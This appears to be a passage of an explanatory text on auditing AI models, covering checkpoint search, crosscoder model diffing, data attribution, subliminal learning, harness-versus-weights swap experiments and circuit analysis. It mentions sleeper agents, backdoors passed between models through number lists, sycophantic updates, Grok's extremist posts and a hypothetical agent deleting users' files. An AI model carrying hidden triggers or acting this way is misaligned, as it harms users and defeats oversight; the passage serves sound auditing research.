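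This shortcut requires the behaviour to appear once and then stay. If it comes and goes, the owner has to test every checkpoint. The prompts, settings and scoring must also stay the same across checkpoints, or a change in the test will look like a change in the model.

Small samples can lead the search to the wrong checkpoint. Suppose 5% of answers are flattering before the change and 10% after it, and the owner uses 7.5% as the cutoff. With 50 answers per checkpoint, each test has about a 25% chance of being wrong, and the chance of at least one error in six tests is about 80%. With 1,000 answers, each test has less than a 1% chance of being wrong.

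Early checkpoints need a different measure because they only continue text and do not yet answer questions like an assistant. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied small models of this kind and measured their preference for an animal by the probability they gave to the animal's name as the next word. They also checked unrelated prompts to make sure the name had not become more likely everywhere.

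Even a perfect search may end at an update that combined several changes, as one GPT-4o update did. To separate the effects of three changes completely, a developer would have to train and test all eight combinations, including the one with no changes.

### Comparing the internal features of two checkpoints

Behavioural tests can find only the changes that someone thought to test for. Model diffing, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) defines it, compares the internal representations of two models to understand how they differ. As a network processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that tends to accompany a particular concept, such as flattery or computer code. A crosscoder is a separate small network that learns one shared list of features for two models. It works as follows:

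1. The researcher runs the same text through both checkpoints and records the activations at a matching layer. Call them a for the old checkpoint and b for the new one.
2. The crosscoder turns a and b into a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of which are zero for any given word.
3. It rebuilds a as the sum of fⱼuⱼ and b as the sum of fⱼvⱼ. Here uⱼ is the direction that stands for feature j in the old checkpoint, and vⱼ its direction in the new one.
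4. Training adjusts the crosscoder to keep both rebuilding errors small while using few features. In the original version it minimises

|a − Σfⱼuⱼ|² + |b − Σfⱼvⱼ|² + λΣfⱼ(|uⱼ| + |vⱼ|)

5. The researcher compares the lengths of uⱼ and vⱼ. If uⱼ is close to zero and vⱼ is not, feature j may be new.
6. The researcher reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly, then adds its direction to the activations to see whether the behaviour follows. This last check is called steering.

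Researchers have used model diffing to study "sleeper agents", which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in their input. They have also used it to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely.

The last term of the formula, the L1 penalty, can produce false positives. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the new checkpoint's activations and 0.04 to the old one's, λ is 0.1, and the feature's strength is 1 whenever the concept appears. For the new checkpoint, the best v minimises (1 − v)² + 0.1v, which gives 0.95. For the old one, the best u minimises (0.04 − u)² + 0.1u. The penalty outweighs the benefit of reconstructing such a small contribution, so u is zero. The feature looks exclusive to the new checkpoint, although the old one also represents the concept.

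*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls this error "complete shrinkage" and describes a second, "latent decoupling", in which the old model represents the same concept through other features on the list. In a comparison of a base model with its chat version, a crosscoder with the L1 penalty identified 3,176 "chat-only" features, most of which failed stricter checks. A version called BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features instead of using the penalty, and most of its chat-only features passed those checks.

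Crosscoders can also miss real differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* notes that the standard design tends to learn features both models share. Newer designs reserve some features for only one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested its design on ten models with traits deliberately trained into them. The design found a relevant feature in all ten, compared with six for an earlier method called DSF, and five and four for two BatchTopK versions. A feature counted only if both steering and the passages that activated it most strongly confirmed its relevance.

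These totals count hits but not false alarms, and the researchers knew which trait to look for in each model. An ordinary update changes many things at once, and the auditor has no list of those changes to check against. A crosscoder can suggest which features to test, but the auditor still has to confirm that a feature changes the behaviour described in the finding.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

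Once a developer has found the stage at which a behaviour appeared, it can look for the examples or rewards responsible. The influence of a training example is how much the behaviour would change if the developer retrained the model without that example. Retraining separately for each of millions of examples is impractical, so data attribution methods estimate the influence from the weights.

A common estimate of an example's influence on a behaviour considers a single training step. Let g be the direction of weight change that raises the error on the example fastest, and h the direction that raises the behaviour's score fastest. A training step of size η moves the weights by −ηg, which changes the score by about −η(h·g). An example with a large positive value pushed the model towards the behaviour. But the formula describes one step from one set of weights, and examples can act together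 or make one another redundant. To confirm a large estimate, the developer has to remove the examples and train again.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a simpler investigation. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. By GPT-5.4, mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which gave the model a playful system prompt. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

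OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI also tracked mentions of the creatures over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the condition being rewarded. Later training may have spread it further by reusing the model's own answers as examples, and the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins.

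Searching data for words also produces false positives. The same search turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data after GPT-5.5 had already started training. The explanation fits the evidence well, but OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained without the signal, which would test it directly.

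### When the data show no sign of the trait

Searching the training data for words would not have revealed the source of the behaviour in the "subliminal learning" experiments that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up and largely repeats it. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt that tells it to love cats, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. Software discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, without the cat prompt. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before.

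In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed between models that shared a base model but not between models with independent starting weights. To see why a shared start helps, suppose the teacher's weights equal the base weights plus a small change Δ, and the student starts from the base weights. For any input, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The part of that move in the direction of Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative. Along that direction, the student therefore either moves towards the teacher or does not move, even if the input consists only of numbers. This guarantee does not hold if the student starts from different weights, because its J is then different.

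Later results conflict on whether a shared base is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the models OLMo and Qwen in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers. Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They trained students under many settings and counted those that were more likely to name the target animal than every control student was. The control students had learned from an unbiased model's numbers.

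| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

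A shared base makes transfer far more likely and usually much larger, but it is not necessary, since a few unrelated pairs also showed large gains, up to 61 points. The Pythia models in the first four rows have only 160 million weights, so the percentages may not hold for current commercial systems.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it appeared only when they trained a compact LoRA adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a Pythia model with a different method. Differences in models and settings may explain the disagreement, and neither result justifies assuming that full fine-tuning is safe.

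Whether a test reveals a behaviour also depends on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in its fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%, so an auditor who tested the student without the prompt could have missed the preference. For cats and eagles, the researchers recovered most of the effect by switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt.

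The numbers contain a trace of the trait, though not one a reader would recognise. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw that preserved only how often each number occurred. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that much of the effect depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Ignoring those positions during training mostly prevented the transfer.

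Lineage can therefore matter even when two models behave alike. Suppose Tarn's owner wants to fine-tune its checkpoint on number puzzles and can get them from either of two models. Both have an equally strong preference for cats, and both produce clean lists of numbers, but one descends from Tarn's checkpoint and the other from an unrelated network. Their behaviour gives the owner no reason to choose one over the other, yet the model descended from Tarn's checkpoint is much more likely to pass on its preference. Harmful traits could be passed on too, since researchers have transferred backdoors between models in this way. The owner should therefore record which model generated each set of training data and which base that model came from.

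## Tracing a failure to the weights or to the software around them

Searching checkpoints and training data can explain a failure only if the weights caused it. A deployed system can also fail because of its harness, its filters or the machines it runs on, and retraining the model will not fix a faulty router. An investigator finds the responsible component by changing one component at a time and checking whether the failure goes away.

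### The swap procedure

Suppose Tarn's owner releases new weights and a new harness in the same week. Soon afterwards, users complain that when they ask Tarn to tidy up a folder, it sometimes deletes files they wanted to keep. The owner still has the old weights and the old harness, so it can investigate as follows:

1. Reproduce the failure. The owner repeats the reported requests under the recorded configuration until Tarn deletes the wrong files again.
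2. Hold everything else fixed, including the requests, the settings, the tools and the time limits.
3. Swap one component. The owner runs the new weights in the old harness, then the old weights in the new harness.
4. Repeat each test many times, because the same version can fail on one run and succeed on the next.
5. Test the combinations, because two changes can do more harm together than either does alone.

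*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest valid design as one that tests each of two models with each of two harnesses, keeping the task order, computing environment, scoring program, API settings and stopping rules the same throughout. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in particle physics, treats the tools and the provider as separate factors.

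The investigator should also check that the failure is real. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that 480 of 731 programming tasks used to test AI agents had to be repaired or discarded. In 44 runs, the agent had edited a file that the old scoring program's tests also changed, so the program could not grade the work and recorded a failure.

### A failure that needs both changes

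Suppose the owner finds these failure rates:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 2% | 4% |
| New weights | 3% | 12% |

The full update raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points. The new weights alone add 1 point and the new harness alone adds 2, so if the two effects simply added up, the rate would be 5%. The remaining 7 points appear only when both components are new:

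12 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 7

Statisticians call this an interaction. It could arise if the new weights make confirmation requests less frequent and the new harness drops the oldest messages, including those in which users listed the files to keep. With the old weights, the system would usually request confirmation before deleting anything, and with the old harness, it would still have the list.

An owner who tried only one swap could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Adding the new weights to the old version raises the rate by only 1 point, so the weights look almost harmless. Putting the old weights back into the failing version removes 8 of the 10 points, so the weights look like the main cause. Similarly, adding the new harness to the old version raises the rate by 2 points, while putting the old harness back into the failing version removes 9.

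The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages over the orders in which the components could have changed:

| Order of change | Points from the weights | Points from the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights first | 3 − 2 = 1 | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| Harness first | 12 − 4 = 8 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The shares always add up to the total and do not depend on which component changed first. But the method gives each component its own effect plus half of the interaction, and the four measurements do not show that half is the right share. If the owner released the harness on Monday and the weights on Thursday, someone could reasonably assign 8 points to the weights, because the rate was 4% just before their release. The split is therefore a convention, and an investigator who reports it should also report all four rates.

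Even the figure of 7 points depends on adding the two effects in percentage points. The new weights alone multiply the original rate by 1.5, and the new harness alone multiplies it by 2. If the effects multiplied, both changes together would give a rate of 6%, leaving 6 points attributable to the combination instead of 7.

Reverting either component removes at least 8 of the 10 points, so the owner can revert whichever is easier, regardless of the split. The split also does not settle who is legally responsible for the lost files.

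The number of requests the owner needs depends on the size of the effect. About 100 requests per version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 12%, but the same chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 3% takes about 3,800 per version. With 1,000 requests for each of the four versions, the interaction has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the owner could distinguish a 7-point interaction from chance. With 100 each, the margin is 8.6 points, and the owner could not.

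### Anthropic's three faults

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run its models.

| Fault | Component | Models | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Router | Sonnet 4 | Counts of misrouted requests: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
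| Stray characters, such as Thai words in English answers | Server configuration | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | A distinctive symptom, absent from other companies' platforms |
| The software sometimes dropped the most likely next word | Compiler, which translates code for a particular chip | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | A short program that fails on Google's TPU chips and works on ordinary processors |

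The router fault began on 5 August and became much worse on 29 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. During this period, about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The router tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

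The compiler fault was a combination like the one in the Tarn example. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code that chooses words and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second fault in the compiler, and that fault then began to affect answers.

This fault was also hard to reproduce, because its appearance depended on the number of requests in a batch and even on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. For Opus 3, the company relied on user reports that matched the symptoms. It added Opus 3 to the affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, ten minutes before it announced that it had identified the root causes and acted on each.

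All of this evidence comes from Anthropic. The short program is the strongest part because it is a swap experiment that changes only the chip. The account includes no quality scores for the same weights before and after each repair, and outsiders could not confirm that the weights had stayed the same. But the stray characters appeared only on Anthropic's own service, so a customer could have found evidence that the fault lay outside the weights by sending the same prompts to Claude through Amazon or Google.

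Anthropic's regular tests had not caught the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since developed tests that better distinguish a working installation from a broken one, and plans to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

### xAI's explanation of Grok's posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes a statement from Grok's account that the cause was an update to code "upstream" of the bot and was "independent of the underlying language model". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update brought back outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports xAI's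 explanation that one of these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts around it, even extremist ones.

Elon Musk had already offered another explanation on 9 July, saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". The next day Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed out that xAI had recently changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. She thought training had probably contributed too.

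xAI's explanation rests on its own investigation. If the explanation is right, the outdated instructions triggered the posts, but it does not follow that the cause was independent of the model. Other weights might have refused to mirror an extremist post whatever the instructions said. To support the stronger claim, xAI would have to give the same instructions to several models and show that they all produced similar posts. In the Tarn example, the equivalent mistake would be to revert the harness, see the failure rate fall from 12% to 3%, and conclude that the new weights had played no part.

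### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A low test score raises the same question as a failure in service, because the harness may have held the model back. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. In the Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface, the model has to decide what to write down in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

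| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score of 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores because the Standard harness gives every model the same interface. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in that harness, so most of the improvement to 62.7% must come from the model. The score of 99.9% measures what Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits the new model with gains that came partly from the harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

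The two headline scores also come from different levels of effort, and at maximum effort in both harnesses the gap is 35.9 points instead of 37.2. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the other, where the scores have almost no room to rise.

OpenAI had already investigated why Sol did so badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of discarding old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

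OpenAI ran this test itself and gives one score for the two changes together, so the contribution of each is unclear. But the games and settings are public, so outsiders can repeat the experiment, which they cannot do with xAI's or most of Anthropic's. The results for Sol and Astra do not make a complete two-by-two table, because ARC Prize's scores for Astra come from a separate, semi-private set of games.

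### Experiments that vary the model and the harness separately

Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of three models and three harnesses twice on 100 programming tasks. The minimal harness could not retry after an error, the improved one added retries and shorter context, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

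| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness around a model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The average variance due to the harness was 7.8 times that due to the model. Zhang and colleagues also count six reversals, in which one model beats another in one harness but loses to it in another. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one solved attempt out of 200, so they may be due to chance.

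Dan and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they ran three models in three ready-made harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The choice of model explained 2.65% of the variance in success, the choice of harness 0.29%, and their interaction 0.36%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and between individual runs. Two of the models scored within 2 points of their best in every harness, but the third, Inkling, solved 91.6% of tasks in one harness and 84.1% in another.

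The choice of models and harnesses explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked models with similar scores and built harnesses of very different quality. Dan and colleagues used harnesses that already worked well, and most scores were above 90%, which left little room for a better harness to help. Tarn's owner could not use either ratio to determine what caused Tarn's failure.

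Dan and colleagues found some failures unrelated to the agent's programming ability. In 13 runs, two of the harnesses gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used. The agent rebuilt part of the software with its own version, and the grader crashed.

The distinction also affects how far an auditor can rely on a leaderboard. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably nine benchmarks rank models and systems, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all lasting differences). Rankings of complete systems (a model with its harness) scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

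Adding tasks would help very little. Let M be the variance between models and let I be the variance from how well particular models suit particular harnesses. With an unlimited number of tasks and n harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models cannot exceed

M / (M + I/n)

If M and I are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.91 with ten. Six of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would improve reliability by at most 0.097. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about the weights should therefore spend the budget on more harnesses.

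Some evidence suggests that rankings are less fragile. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes Ndzomga's study of 33 harnesses, in which changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the order of the systems stable. Small studies can also exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by 26.7 percentage points, but each combination had only 15 tasks, so the difference amounts to four tasks and could be due to chance.

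### The Inference Attribution Problem

Swap experiments require access to the components. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, argues that an observer who sees only a service's answers may be unable to tell whether a behaviour comes from training or from run-time steering, which changes the model's output as it is generated. He calls this the Inference Attribution Problem.

Suppose people ask an assistant to recommend one of three brands. The weights give brand A a probability of 50%, B 30% and C 20%. The provider has a deal with brand A, so its software multiplies these probabilities by 1.4, 2/3 and 1/2 before picking a brand. The assistant now recommends A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. A second provider trains a model that produces 70%, 20% and 10% without this adjustment. Both services recommend the brands at the same rates, so no number of requests can show which provider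 is adjusting the probabilities.

Let P be the probabilities that the weights produce and Q any other set of probabilities. Camargo proves that a provider can turn P into Q by multiplying each probability by Q/P, as long as P is above zero for every word that Q could produce. Language models nearly always meet this condition, because they give almost every word at least a tiny probability.

The proof shows that both explanations are possible, not that they are equally likely. The provider would need the right multipliers for every conversation, and calculating them could take a second model as capable as the one it was imitating. A crude rule that favours one brand is much easier to build, and people might notice it when the brand appears where it makes no sense. Camargo presents no evidence that any major provider secretly steers answers for political or commercial reasons.

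For the same reason, an equality test that finds a difference cannot show whether steering caused it. An auditor with access to the weights can narrow the possibilities by running them alone. If the preference for brand A appears, the weights are enough to produce it. If it does not, either the service runs other weights or something around the weights causes the preference.

Camargo suggests extending attestation to the rules for steering and word choice, so that the provider commits to a hash of each as well as to a hash of the weights. This would reveal a change in the rules but not whether they are fair.

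An auditor can report that the service recommends brand A in 70% of answers without knowing whether the weights or the surrounding software cause it, because the finding is about the deployed system. To report that the model is biased, the auditor must trace the bias to the weights, since another company that hosts the same weights will inherit the bias only if the weights produce it.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

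Some systems divide a task among several agents, for example one that plans, one that searches the web and one that writes code. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find the agent and the step responsible when such a system fails. The paper introduced a dataset, Who&When, with 184 labelled failures from 127 systems.

The dataset's definition of a responsible step resembles a swap experiment. A mistake is "decisive" if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the responsible step.

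Three experts divided the failure records among themselves and labelled each failure with an agent, a step and a reason. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, discussed those until they all agreed, and then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure.

The researchers had language models search each record for the mistake all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained it. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the failures of Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, the best accuracy for steps was only 8.77%. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were not accurate enough for practical use either, though more recent models may do better.

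The human labels are also uncertain, because the experts judged from the records what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly, and did not rerun the systems to check. An investigator who can restart a system from a saved step could test such a judgment by replacing the suspected action and running the rest several times.

Attributing a failure to the earliest mistake is a convention, like the Shapley split. Suppose a search agent reports the wrong date and a checking agent fails to notice. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure, but under this convention only the search agent, whose mistake came first, is responsible.

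Naming the agent that failed also does not show whether its weights were at fault. In all the systems that the researchers generated automatically, every agent ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The agent that failed differed from the others in its instructions, its tools and what it had seen of the conversation, so changing any of these might have prevented the mistake. A better model in the same role might also have prevented it. To find out which, the investigator would have to swap that agent's model and instructions separately, as Tarn's owner did with the weights and the harness.

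## Identifying modules inside a network

If an investigation traces a failure to the weights, the owner may want to know which part of the network is responsible, so that it can repair that part alone. An auditor could then check whether that part is still there after the next update. When the researcher removes a small group of units from Tarn's checkpoint, refusals fall from 700 to 50 out of 1,000. This does not yet show that refusal "belongs to" those units, because they may do other work, and other units may also be able to produce refusals.

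### Structural and functional modules

A structural module is a part of a network that someone can identify from the design or weights without running the network. In a transformer, each layer's structural modules include attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a block of hidden units that processes each word separately. Some designers divide this block into experts. A cluster of units with strong connections to one another is also a structural module, although nobody designed it.

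A functional module is whatever set of weights or activations a task depends on, wherever it lies in the network. Researchers look for one by interfering with the network while it runs. In ablation, they replace a part's output with zero, its average, or its value on an unrelated prompt. In patching, they copy a part's output from a run on one chosen prompt into a run on another. If copying an attention head's output from a question about France into one about Sweden changes the answer from "Stockholm" to "Paris", that head probably carries information about the country. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that can perform a task while the rest of the network is switched off or held at neutral values.

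### Finding clusters of connected units

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules using only the weights:

1. They treated each unit as a point and each connection as a line whose strength is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign.
2. A standard clustering program divided the units into 12 groups, aiming for strong connections inside groups and weak ones between them.
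3. They scored the division. For each group, they divided the total strength of the connections leaving it by the total strength of all its units' connections, then added up the 12 results. A low score means well-separated groups.
4. They shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the network again and compared the scores. Repeating this 50 times showed whether the clusters reflected how training had arranged the weights or only how large the weights were.

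In a small example, units A and C are in one layer and B and D are in the next. The connections A–B and C–D have strength 9, and A–D and C–B have strength 1. Each unit's connections add up to 10, so the total for the group {A, B} is 20, of which 2 comes from connections that leave the group. The ratio is therefore 0.1 for {A, B}, and it is the same for {C, D}. The score is the sum of the two ratios, 0.2. If all four connections had strength 5, the score would be 1.

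Trained networks were usually more clustered than untrained ones, and large image classifiers were reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. But the separation was modest. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

### Finding the weights a task needs

A cluster may not have a distinct function. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object that one unit can serve two functions through different weights, so grouping units may not separate the functions. They searched for functional modules among individual weights instead. They froze a trained network and gave each weight a switch that keeps it or sets it to zero. They trained only the switches on one task, with a penalty for each weight kept. The weights left on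 after training form the module for that task. Reversing every switch removes the module and keeps the rest of the network.

In one experiment, a network had to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. A single addition module could have computed both sums.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
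| Module for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Everything except the module for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Module for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| Everything except the module for c + d | 92% | 21% |

The network had learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights. Fixing a fault in one copy would leave the other unchanged. Csordás and colleagues also found weights in image classifiers that mattered for only one class. When they removed the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network began to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three often appear against blue backgrounds.

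Neither study tested whether clusters of units match the weights that a task needs. Filan and colleagues did find a hint of a link. They trained some networks to add two different digits shown side by side, and others on pairs showing the same digit twice. The networks trained on different digits were more clustered, relative to shuffled copies. But the results were ambiguous for networks trained on a simple mixture of two datasets.

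### Experts in current models

Mixture-of-experts models are a more practical test of whether structure and function coincide, because their designers have already divided them into experts. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested Command A+, an open-weight model with 218 billion weights. For each token, the model uses eight of its 128 experts, plus one that is always on. For each of six kinds of text, the researchers picked the 16 experts that the model used most disproportionately. They wrote down their predictions, then stopped the router from choosing each group in turn.

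The table shows how much the removal raised the average surprisal of the correct text. A rise of 1.80 means the model gave the correct tokens about a sixth of their earlier probability.

| Family removed | Rise on its own subject | Upper range for 16 random experts | Largest rise on a related subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
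| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

A family of experts counted as a module if removing it did more damage in its own area than removing random experts, and at most a third as much damage elsewhere. After allowing for sampling error, only the Arabic family passed. The maths experts looked different when measured by accuracy. Removing them lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a maths test and by 11 on a general one, which suggests that both tests draw on the same experts. However, the maths test had only 25 questions, so the 16-point drop amounts to four questions.

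*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues the opposite, that the single expert is a valid unit of analysis. Its researchers labelled experts in a smaller model, OLMoE, and wrote prompts to match the labels of 30 of them. On matching prompts, the expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, the model did not use it in 80% of cases. These labels can be much narrower than "maths" or "code", so both results could be right. But the experiment only measured how much an expert contributes. It did not test whether other experts could replace one that was removed.

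Studies that did remove experts found real but incomplete effects. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that removing the experts linked to a fact often, but far from always, made the model unable to answer. Removal was much less effective for facts that the model knew in more than 80% of the languages tested.

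### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a careful search for the parts behind a behaviour can have more than one correct answer. This can happen in a network with only two inputs and four hidden units. Its inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and its task, called XOR, is to answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1.

| Unit | Computes | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(a − b) | 1 |
| 2 | ReLU(b − a) | 1 |
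| 3 | ReLU(a + b) | 1 |
| 4 | ReLU(a + b − 1) | −2 |

The network adds the weighted results and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5. When exactly one input is 1, units 1 and 2 together contribute 1, and so do units 3 and 4. Otherwise each pair contributes 0. Each pair therefore solves the task alone, by a different method. Units 1 and 2 check whether the inputs differ, while units 3 and 4 count the ones and cancel the count if there are two. Six of the 16 possible subsets of units give the right answer for every input.

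Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether researchers' usual criteria guarantee a single explanation for a behaviour. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and tried two strategies. One was to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. The other was to start with a possible algorithm and look for parts of the network that carry out its steps. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. In a network trained on XOR, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly and 159 ways to map an algorithm onto the network. The number of explanations grew with network size, and they counted 3,209 circuits in an experiment with handwritten digits.

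Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to use it to predict and control the network. An engineer can use either pair of units to predict what the XOR network will answer. But an engineer who deletes units 1 and 2 to stop the network from computing XOR will fail.

### Whether this matters for language models

The networks in that study were tiny, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same result in GPT-2, an early language model trained on ordinary text. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They searched for one circuit, then for a second, with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time.

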